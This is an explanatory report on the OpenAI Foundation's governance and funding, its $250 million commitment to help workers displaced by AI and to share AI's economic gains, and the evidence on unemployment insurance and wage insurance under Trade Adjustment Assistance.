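# OpenAI Foundation programs for displaced workers and for sharing the gains from AI

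## The OpenAI Foundation and its giving before May 2026

On 27 May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, committed an initial $250 million to what it calls economic futures. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the announcement post by Siddarth and Zaremba, set out three areas of work: measuring how AI changes the economy, supporting workers and communities through near-term disruption, and finding ways to share the economic gains broadly. By early December 2026 the Foundation had apparently not publicly identified any grant as part of this commitment.

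Support through near-term disruption mostly means helping displaced workers. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer no longer needs the work, such as a translator whose agency has switched to machine translation or a clerk whose office closes. The term excludes people who quit or are dismissed for misconduct.

The proposals for sharing gains respond to a possible fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than the owners of capital. Suppose a country's income is $100 and workers receive $60. If income grows to $120 while total pay stays at $60, the labor share drops from 60% to 50%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Unemployment benefits would not address this change, so the Foundation treats job loss and a falling labor share as separate problems.

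### Control, shares and cash

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after pressure from both offices. The revised restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must by law pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders.

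The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which is separate from the shares that make up its financial stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds the Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell its material assets or, with some exceptions for another class of stock, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

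The Foundation's financial stake is conventional stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts it at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Under the terms of the California memorandum, the Foundation could sell some of this stock to pay for grants and still appoint every director, although a 26% holding would not normally give a shareholder control of the board.

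The Foundation's directors decide whether and when to sell, and most of them also sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the eight did, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee on safety and security and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. One of the seven was to leave the company's board within a year.

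On top of the 26%, the Foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive further shares at a set price. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive these shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, in 2040. It will receive more shares the further the price is above that threshold. If the number of shares stayed constant, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant" and gives no formula for it. The warrant already has a value on paper. The Foundation's latest tax filing lists $26.8 billion in rights to shares, alongside $140.2 billion in equity, at the end of 2025. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes it at length.

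The OpenAI Foundation holds almost all its wealth in OpenAI, so to make grants in dollars it has to sell shares, borrow against them, or obtain cash from the company or from donors. Selling is harder when a company is not listed on a stock market, because the seller must find private buyers and the company's own rules may restrict the sale. OpenAI moved toward a listing in June 2026 by submitting a confidential filing, but it had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would make the shares easier to sell, but the Foundation's wealth would still rise and fall with their value for as long as it held them.

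At first, the nonprofit had far less cash than wealth on paper. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the filing that Slashdot quotes. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, so most of the money for those grants must have arrived after the year began, or still had to arrive when the Foundation announced them.

The Foundation's board can decide how quickly to close this gap, because US law sets no minimum pace for its giving. Most large American foundations are private foundations, which must pay out 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so the 5% rule does not apply to it, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

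The California memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This help could matter a good deal to a program that builds AI tools for job seekers, but it does not count toward the $250 million.

### From $7.6 million a year to the People-First AI Fund

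A figure in a foundation's announcement can refer to money that has been committed, approved, or disbursed. A commitment is a promise to spend a sum on some purpose, often before anyone knows who will receive it. Approval assigns an amount to a named grant. Disbursement is the payment, which may come in installments over several years. Adding a commitment to the grants later made from it counts the same money twice.

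The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The New York Times. Those totals cover all of its programs, not only work on jobs.

Before 2025 the nonprofit gave away very little. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) cites tax filings showing that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it made $7.6 million in grants and received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University whom Beaty consulted, cautioned against reading too much into such forms, since they reveal little about whether OpenAI's products themselves serve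 the charitable mission. The forms do show how much it granted, however, and the nonprofit had little recent experience of running a program thirty times the size of its 2024 grantmaking.

The change began while OpenAI was still negotiating with the attorneys general. In 2025 it convened a temporary Nonprofit Commission, whose members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a large health foundation. The commission, which had no binding powers, gathered views from more than 100 organizations and 500 individuals. It recommended that OpenAI put far more resources into its nonprofit and consult communities about how AI was affecting them.

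One result was a $50 million fund for American nonprofits, which OpenAI promised in July 2025 and opened to applicants on 8 September. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) listed its three purposes as public understanding of AI, community projects that use it, and economic opportunity. The third was the first part of the nonprofit's new giving to touch on work and income. It covered training for future jobs, especially for young people; tools for caregivers and local businesses; efforts to help workers build economic security; and cooperatives and other businesses that share what they earn. OpenAI said it preferred projects that enhance human work to projects that replace it.

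The rules favored small and mid-sized local organizations. Applicants had to be US public charities with annual budgets under $10 million, and OpenAI said it would mainly consider those with budgets above $500,000. Applicants did not need to be using AI already, but they could not pass the money on to other groups. Departments of larger institutions, such as a workforce center inside a university, were ineligible.

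In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of the nearly 3,000 organizations that applied, an average of about $195,000 each. PICO California, a faith-based organizing network in a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, received $450,000. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the round OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to that time and reported that the recipients' work ranged from technology training for young people to mental health support for veterans.

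The announcements do not give enough detail to calculate how much of the $40.5 million helped people find or keep work. The grants were unrestricted, so each recipient could spend the money on any part of its charitable work. This suits small organizations, which often struggle to pay rent and salaries out of project grants. But it also means that the round did not test any particular measure for displaced workers, so it should not be expected to provide evidence about which measures succeed.

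In spring 2026 the Foundation gave out the remaining $9.5 million. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* names six recipients, whose work has little to do with employment. Five work in health. Every Cure looks for new uses of existing drugs, and OCHIN helps rural and community clinics adopt digital tools. Dollar For, whose work is closest to household finances, helps low-income patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven and had cleared more than $150 million in medical debt. The sixth recipient, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, trains local reporters to use AI. The Foundation promised another $50 million for 2026, which went to 163 nonprofits that October, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

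The tax filing lists the original fund's first round, about $41 million in awards to more than 200 organizations in 2025, as the nonprofit's own giving. A reader could easily mistake the fund for a corporate gift because OpenAI announced it on the company's website, before the nonprofit had its present name.

### The $25 billion and $1 billion pledges

On the day the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, announced a $25 billion commitment, orders of magnitude larger than the earlier sums. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) divided it between two areas. The first was health and curing diseases, beginning with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The second was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which Taylor compared to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from attacks over the internet.

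Neither area covered jobs. The commitment had no timetable, and OpenAI declined to give one when The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked. At the closing valuation, $25 billion was nearly a fifth of the Foundation's stake, so raising it through share sales would mean selling about that much of the holding, or less if the share price kept rising.

The Foundation first named jobs in its plans on 24 March 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four fields: jobs and economic impact, the life sciences (including the search for cures), support for local communities, and AI resilience. Taylor counted early investments toward the earlier $25 billion pledge as part of this $1 billion, so the two overlap. Spending on jobs, however, falls outside the two areas that the $25 billion was for.

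At that stage the work on jobs was much less developed than the rest. The life sciences program already had three chosen topics, including Alzheimer's disease, and a head, Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. AI resilience was headed by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and its first topics were the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Taylor named no leader, projects or budget for jobs and economic impact. He wrote that the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners, economists and policymakers, and intended to put "substantial resources" behind the most promising ideas. More detail was to follow within weeks.

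Fortune's headline for Beaty's article presented the whole $1 billion as a response to jobs that AI would destroy, but the article also lists health research and children's mental health among the purposes.

The details came nine weeks later, in the commitment of 27 May, which Zaremba wrote with Divya Siddarth. It gave the work on jobs its first budget, $250 million. If the Foundation spent all of it within the year Taylor had described, it would make up a quarter of the $1 billion minimum. But Siddarth and Zaremba set no deadline for spending the money and did not mention the $1 billion plan, so it is unclear how much of the $250 million belongs to that first year.

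## What the May 2026 commitment promises

Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will change the economy, and that society has less time than usual to get ready. They presented the $250 million as a way to prepare by funding "concrete institutional options" that people can test, revise and expand. For example, a state might try wage insurance on a few thousand people so that officials know how to run it if layoffs rise.

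Zaremba already led the Foundation's work on AI resilience. Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which seeks public input on the direction of AI. In the Fast Forward interview *Divya Siddarth is shaping AI with global input*, she described her mission as giving people the collective agency to steer AI and to use it on their most pressing problems. That concern probably helped shape the announcement, which came with an invitation to the public to describe what they were seeing in their jobs, communities and economic lives.

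The Foundation plans to fund independent measurement and forecasting of AI's economic effects under the first of the three areas, "Understanding the Shift". "Supporting the Transition" covers help for workers, and "Building for Long-term Economic Security" covers ideas for sharing the gains.

### Support for workers and communities

Siddarth and Zaremba suggested that people who lose a job get support while they look for another and easier access to unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a worker's wage for a limited time. They also suggested expanding wage insurance (which they call wage loss insurance), which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Another suggestion was to match people to vacancies by translating their experience into new roles and making it easier to enter growing sectors. An insurance clerk, for example, may not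 realize that a hospital's billing office needs someone who can read a claim. They were less enthusiastic about retraining, which they thought might be part of the answer although the evidence on traditional programs is mixed.

They want the program to do more than put people back in work, and are interested in giving workers agency over how AI enters the workplace and citizens a voice in the institutions that shape economic change. They did not specify whether agency means consultation, a negotiated contract or a veto. They also want to learn when work gives people meaning, purpose and satisfaction, and how more people could have such work.

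Another part of the money would help governments and public institutions deliver these programs. Even with more generous unemployment benefits, people could go without money for months if state offices process claims slowly. Siddarth and Zaremba think AI could speed up public services, and they promised to fund attempts to do so. They also hope for AI tools that help people make career decisions, get healthcare guidance and deal with legal and financial questions, especially where such expertise is scarce. They added that these tools will work only if people can access them, providers introduce them carefully, and future users help design them.

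The stated test of success is whether people end up in better and steadier jobs, with a wider range of capabilities and more genuine economic choices. This is a stricter test than whether participants find a job. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 takes a $40,000 warehouse job six weeks after a layoff. A reemployment rate would count this as a success, but the bookkeeper has lost a third of the old salary and may have less secure work. Evaluators can compare participants' pay and time in a job with those of similar people who received no help. It is less clear how they would measure capabilities or choices, and the announcement doesn't define either or set thresholds for them.

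### Sharing the gains if wages fall behind

Siddarth and Zaremba do not expect these transition measures to be enough if automation accelerates, if economic gains become highly concentrated, or if the share of income that flows through wages changes significantly. They did not explain why, but the reason is that unemployment insurance and wage insurance support workers for a set time as they move from one job to the next. They help most when workers can find another reasonably paid job. If employers automate jobs faster than new ones appear, workers' benefits can run out before they find one.

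A falling labor share also affects people who never lose a job. In the earlier example of a country whose income grows to $120 while pay stays at $60, workers would need another $12 to keep their 60% share. Many governments rely heavily on taxes on pay, so a smaller labor share could also leave them with less money for benefits just as more people need them. Siddarth and Zaremba added that workers may have less bargaining power when the labor share falls.

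The case for new institutions depends partly on how likely such an economy is. Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledged wide disagreement about that but argued that society cannot wait for certainty. A skeptic could accept this and still prefer familiar tools, such as higher taxes on profits and larger government benefits, which don't require a new institution. Siddarth and Zaremba's own list of ways to raise revenue begins with a similar measure, shifting taxes from labor toward capital and economic rents. An economic rent is income beyond what someone needs to keep supplying a product or resource, such as the extra profit of a company with no competitors.

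The list also includes windfall mechanisms, rules that take part of a company's profits once they pass an exceptionally high level. The last idea is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or dividends. Siddarth and Zaremba named Norway's Government Pension Fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund as models.

They suggested that tax rates, contributions or dividends could adjust automatically to signs such as displacement, extraordinary returns or a change in the labor share. For example, a law might set a surcharge on profits at zero while the labor share is 58% or higher, and raise it by one percentage point for each point below that. At a labor share of 55%, the surcharge would be 3%. Legislators could pass such a rule without agreeing on a forecast, because it would do nothing unless the labor share fell below 58%. But they would need a measure of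 the labor share that both companies and unions trusted.

Siddarth and Zaremba listed several ways to distribute the money: income, capital, public goods, essential services, and jobs or public works programs. They also listed access to the computing power that runs AI and new forms of data governance, which would change who controls data and who benefits from it. They want people to have "durable claims" on growth, which suggests a continuing right to a share rather than a one-time payment. For example, a person who owns part of a fund has such a claim for as long as the fund lasts.

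Siddarth and Zaremba did not choose among these ideas. They want to turn promising ones into testable designs and work out how each would be financed, who would run it, what risks it might create and what evidence would show that it works. The Foundation could test a dividend by paying a few hundred people each month and studying the results, but a tax would be harder to test because only a government can levy one. The announcement does not specify how a tax pilot would work or whether OpenAI itself would pay into a windfall mechanism or a public wealth fund.

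### Grants, open calls and direct work

Outside organizations can receive money through grants, open calls and institutional partnerships. In an open call, the Foundation publishes its criteria and invites applications, as it did for the People-First AI Fund. The new program will be open to more kinds of applicants than that fund, which was limited to smaller US charities. Soni and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*, that grants would go to nonprofits and a wide range of other organizations.

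The Foundation also plans to help start new projects and to build its own team. Soni and Seetharaman reported that this team would run some programs directly, whereas a typical nonprofit funder only distributes grants. A later job advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, gives one example of what direct work may involve. The head, paid $300,000 to $600,000, would hire a small team to study what economics looks like if AI matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. For each experiment, the head would decide whether to hire someone, make a grant, offer a fellowship, bring in an adviser or commission research. One possible project is a "world-simulator", which fits the interest Siddarth and Zaremba expressed in using many AI agents to model how an economy might evolve. The lab may produce useful policy research, but the advertisement mentions no service for people who have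 lost their jobs.

Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year", meaning by the end of December 2026. An initiative could be a grant, an open call or a partnership, so the Foundation could meet that date by inviting applications, well before any displaced worker received help.

### Firm promises and missing details

Siddarth and Zaremba used "will" for some plans and much looser language for others. The table sorts their statements about workers and about sharing gains by how firmly they committed the Foundation.

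| Wording | Support for workers | Sharing the gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | Invest in the capacity of public institutions; fund AI for public services; fund pilots of several approaches | Support research to inform decisions |
| "Intend" or "want" | Fund approaches that help people now | Turn promising ideas into testable designs |
| "Interested in" | A say for workers over AI; AI tools for the people whom existing systems serve least | Economic simulations that use AI |
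| Possible needs, or ideas to study | Job search support; unemployment insurance; wage insurance; translating experience; pathways into growing sectors; retraining | Taxes on capital and rents; windfall mechanisms; public wealth funds; all the forms of distribution |

The best-known measures for displaced workers are all in the bottom row. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that people "may need" wage insurance and easier access to unemployment insurance, but did not promise to pay for either. The Foundation could meet its commitment by piloting other measures. Its firmest promise on worker support concerns the agencies that run such programs, and it could help unemployed people indirectly if the agencies processed claims faster.

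The Foundation did not divide the $250 million among the three areas. An equal split would give each about $83 million, but it could spend most of the money on measurement and still meet the terms of the announcement. The Foundation called the sum "initial" but did not promise a second one. It also promised pilots "at a meaningful scale" without stating how many there would be or how many people each would reach.

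The announcement has no rules on which workers would qualify. A program could help anyone whose job disappears, or only people who lose work because of AI. The narrower rule would be hard to apply, because a company may introduce AI, lose customers and move work abroad in the same year. A worker laid off that year would struggle to prove which change caused the layoff.

Siddarth and Zaremba did not choose locations either. They want to help people around the world and showed particular concern for low- and middle-income countries. They mentioned Norway and Alaska, but only as models for wealth funds. Location matters because easier access to unemployment insurance would do little in a country that has none. A pilot of cash payments or public jobs might make more sense there.

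The announcement does not name a head for the program. Zaremba had a larger program to run. Heath (2026) interviewed him within a week of the announcement for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and the interview was about the $25 billion pledge and AI resilience.

It is also unclear whether the $250 million for work on jobs counts toward that pledge. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, published a week after the announcement, Zaremba called the new work the Jobs and Economic Futures program. He wrote in a footnote that AI's economic effects belong to the broader resilience agenda, but that the Foundation was developing this work separately because of the scale of the transition. Even so, the Foundation advertised the Econ Lab job under AI Resilience, and on 1 October its home page listed three priority programs, none of them specifically about jobs. AI resilience is one of the two areas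 covered by the $25 billion, so the Foundation could count the $250 million toward the pledge if it treats jobs as part of resilience. If it keeps the programs separate, the $250 million is in addition to the $25 billion.

### First press coverage

Early reports connected the commitment to layoffs that were already happening. Soni and Seetharaman wrote that AI tools able to automate tasks such as coding had raised fears of widespread job losses. They noted that Block, an American payments company, and Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, had both cited AI efficiencies when cutting jobs. Such statements are weak evidence of how many jobs AI replaced, because a company may prefer to credit new technology rather than admit that it hired too many people. Soni and Seetharaman did not report that the Foundation had offered help to workers at either company.

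Quartz described the goal as cushioning workers and economies against the upheaval from AI, which fits the transition measures better than the proposals for taxes and wealth funds. The American Bazaar also covered those proposals but introduced the program as an initiative by Sam Altman. Altman had promoted it on X, describing its subjects as measurement, transition support and "new approaches to broadly shared prosperity", and had correctly attributed the $250 million to the Foundation.

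The Deep View's newsletter article *OpenAI prepares for AI’s economic shock* judged the commitment good public relations and in OpenAI's own interest, since a weak economy would make its products harder to sell. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* discussed the announcement in the context of a debate over whether AI would cause a "jobs apocalypse", and counted Altman among those who now considered such predictions overblown. Holding that view is consistent with supporting the program, because Siddarth and Zaremba had not predicted mass unemployment either.

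## Unemployment benefits and wage insurance for displaced workers

A program that helps only people who lose work to AI has to tell them apart from everyone else who loses a job. The United States faced a similar problem with foreign trade. From 1962 to 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered training and extended unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from TAA's wage insurance scheme for older workers.

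### Deciding whether AI caused a job loss

To get TAA help, workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor. Each petition covered a whole plant rather than one person (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024). An investigator then looked for one of three causes: the plant had lost sales to imports, the company had moved production abroad, or the plant supplied or bought from a firm affected in either way. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at the plant between set dates qualified.

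Investigators could subpoena confidential company records, but they still had to use a lot of judgment, partly because a plant that faced foreign competition might also be automating. They approved 60.6% of petitions over the life of the program. Many of the petitions they denied looked much like the ones they approved. The department assigned cases at random to investigators, some of whom were more lenient than others, so workers' benefits depended partly on who handled their case.

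AI would probably be harder than imports to identify as a cause of job losses. A factory that loses an order to a foreign supplier can often name the customer and the date, but a company that gives its staff an AI system may hire fewer people over the next few years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld noted in *Challenger Report* (2026). Some of those workers will retire or leave anyway, so part of the reduction may involve no layoffs for an investigator to examine.

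### Estimates of AI job losses

The simplest count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from employers' own statements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. They blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the firm's figures. The number of cuts blamed on AI was up 160% from a year earlier.

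The monthly numbers are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, and a few large announcements can cause a jump like that. The count also includes cuts that companies will spread over years, and its accuracy depends on employers being candid about their reasons, but it excludes companies that stop hiring without announcing anything.

Payroll records and household surveys avoid the problem of employers' motives, but economists who use them disagree about whether AI has reduced employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among experienced workers in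 the same occupations was stable.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar effect in a government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

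These findings are partly compatible. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

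An eligibility rule like TAA's would exclude workers who fit that pattern. Suppose a marketing assistant loses her job because her employer goes bankrupt, then searches for a year because other companies now use AI for the work she does. Her petition would fail because AI did not cause her layoff, even though it may well be the reason she is still unemployed.

Forecasts of job losses from AI are much larger than any current count. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In June he had estimated the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 1.5 million a year, roughly ten times the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

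The estimate assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague used the same assumption and estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, points out that Briggs described these workers in June as "reallocated to new positions" and in October as displaced. Wage insurance would help only those who find new positions.

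Briggs expects the losses to be heavier in recessions. In past decades, US employers cut routine jobs such as clerical and machine work mostly during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. In October 2026 unemployment was only 4.1%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If Briggs is right, low AI job losses in a healthy economy are poor evidence of how large the losses will be in the next downturn.

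### Aid for AI job losses or for all job losses

Several proposals would nevertheless create a separate benefit for people who lose work to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argued for "AI Displacement Insurance", arguing that Congress should modernize the American system, which dates from 1935, before mass layoffs begin. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu proposed AI Adjustment Insurance, which would combine longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported that in May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was working on a bill to pay income support to people retraining after losing jobs to AI.

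All of these would need a test of whether AI caused the job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposed that approach: "We don’t need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." It argues that a safety net should support workers who need it, whatever caused their job loss, and that unemployment insurance already exists for this purpose but needs repair. The TAA record supports this view on administrative grounds. A separate program also has to find the workers who qualify. TAA served about 200,000 people in each of 2010 and 2011, but only 21,286 in 2021.

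The main argument for a narrow program is cost. A government may not be able to afford generous help, such as two years of wage insurance, for everybody. But it can ration help without asking what caused each layoff. In a Canadian trial of wage insurance in the 1990s, people qualified if they had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous employment, which a clerk could check against payroll records. A government could also limit help to mass layoffs or to particular industries.

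In June 2026, Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, suggested another way to avoid the problem. Its framework groups policies into tiers by how much AI disrupts the economy, and policymakers would judge at each level whether they needed the next tier. They would be making a decision about the whole labor market instead of about each worker. They would still have to agree on what the data show, and the studies by Kaymak and by Fairlie and Wu suggest that this might be hard.

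### How unemployment insurance works and who misses out

The federal government and the states jointly run unemployment insurance in the United States. Employers fund it through a tax on wages. Benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states outside recessions. To qualify, a person must generally have earned enough over roughly the previous year, have lost their job through no fault of their own, and keep looking for work.

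The payments are modest. Hyman and colleagues used an average benefit of $5,031 per quarter in their calculations, or about $390 a week. That average would replace 29% of the lost pay of a worker who had earned $70,000 a year.

Many unemployed people receive no unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that studies inequality, is particularly concerned about entry-level, self-employed, part-time and gig workers. Graduates looking for a first job have no earnings record to support a claim. Freelancers usually have no employer paying into the unemployment insurance fund for them. Part-time workers may earn too little to qualify, or may lose their claim because they can't accept full-time work.

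AI may be hitting some of these groups hardest. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that the damage so far has fallen on workers aged 22 to 25, many of the people affected will have little or no work history. AI can now do part of the work of freelance translators and illustrators, who can lose most of their clients without qualifying for benefits.

People who qualify may still not claim benefits, because they don't know they are eligible or because they give up on a complicated application. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims did not rise with the unemployment rate in 2026, and treats this as a sign that the system is disconnected from the people it should serve. Kaymak's findings suggest another explanation. If unemployment rises because people search for longer, rather than because more of them lose jobs, new claims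 need not rise.

In announcing the $250 million, Siddarth and Zaremba used the phrase "easier access to unemployment insurance". This could therefore mean either helping eligible people get their money, through simpler forms, faster decisions and more staff, or changing who is eligible. An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams called for both an easier process and coverage for part-time, gig and temporary workers.

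If a translation agency's employee loses work to AI, a better state unemployment website might get the first payment out in two weeks rather than eight. It would do nothing for a freelancer who loses the same work, because the freelancer has no claim to submit. The Foundation could pay a state to improve its website, but only legislators could extend benefits to freelancers. The Foundation could still fund a trial of similar payments for freelancers and give legislators the results.

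Even if every worker were covered, benefits would still run out. Legislators could extend them, though critics worry that longer benefits discourage people from taking jobs. Marinescu considers such effects generally limited and less relevant if AI makes jobs scarce. Benefits also end when a person takes a new job, however low the pay, and wage insurance would then start.

### How wage insurance works

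TAA's scheme paid half the difference between the old and new pay:

annual payment = ½ × (old annual pay − new annual pay)

Congress introduced a version of wage insurance as a pilot in 2002 and as a permanent program in 2009. Under the permanent program's standard rules, a worker had to belong to a group with an approved Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petition, be at least 50 when starting the new job, and earn no more than $50,000 a year from it. Total payments could not exceed $10,000 over two years. From 2009 to 2011, the limits were $55,000 in pay and $12,000 in payments.

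The two years began when the worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Someone who used up 26 weeks of benefits and started work six months later had 18 months of wage insurance left. The money went directly to the worker. The new employer had no role and did not know who was eligible.

The table shows the payments a worker over 50 would receive under the standard rules if they find a job before unemployment benefits run out and stay in it for two years.

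| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $38,000 | $3,500 | $7,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $70,000 | $48,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| $70,000 | $51,000 | $9,500 | $0, because the new pay is over $50,000 |

The worker whose pay drops from $70,000 to $48,000 would receive about $917 a month and reach the $10,000 cap in the eleventh month. Over two years, the payments would cover less than a quarter of the $44,000 in lost pay. TAA's limits suited the people it served. Those in the study by Hyman and colleagues had earned about $45,000 a year before losing their jobs, and 85% of people who drew wage insurance never reached the cap. A scheme for accountants or programmers would need higher limits to offer much protection.

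The pay limit also gives some workers a reason to choose a lower-paying job. Over two years, a worker who used to earn $70,000 would receive $110,000 before tax from a $50,000 job, including wage insurance, but only $102,000 from a $51,000 job. Hyman and colleagues found that new salaries did not cluster just below the limit, so workers do not seem to have responded to this incentive.

Economists expect wage insurance to shorten unemployment as well as replace income. Suppose someone who earned $50,000 can take a $30,000 job now or hold out for one at $40,000. The second job pays $10,000 more a year, but if insurance covers half the lost wages, the two jobs bring in $40,000 and $45,000, so waiting gains only $5,000. The worker then has less reason to turn down the first offer. Insurance also raises the income from any job below the old salary, which is a reason to search harder.

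### What happened in the United States and Canada

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to estimate the effects of wage insurance. Workers who lost their jobs just before 50 should be much like those who lost them just after, except that only the older group could immediately choose wage insurance. The researchers linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Most of these workers lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013. The researchers left out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, since those workers had access to the scheme for only part of the period.

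Workers become eligible for wage insurance at 50, but disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, and some people who receive them stop working. To separate the two effects, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose TAA petitions the government had denied, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the job loss, employment in this group was 7.7 percentage points lower just above the age cutoff than just below it. Among workers with approved petitions, it was 8.8 points higher. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of being eligible for wage insurance.

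Nearly half of that estimate comes from the denied group, so it would be too high if disability rules affected those workers more than workers with approved petitions. A check at age 55 gives some evidence that they did not. Disability benefits become easier still to get at that age, while wage insurance does not change, and employment among workers with approved petitions fell by about as much as it had in the denied group at 50. Even without the adjustment for the denied group, the 8.8-point rise is substantial.

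Over four years, eligible workers spent almost four months less out of work and earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of 27% over the $68,630 that workers just under the limit earned. Eligible workers mainly found jobs sooner. They were no more likely ever to find one, and the employment gap closed by the end of the four years.

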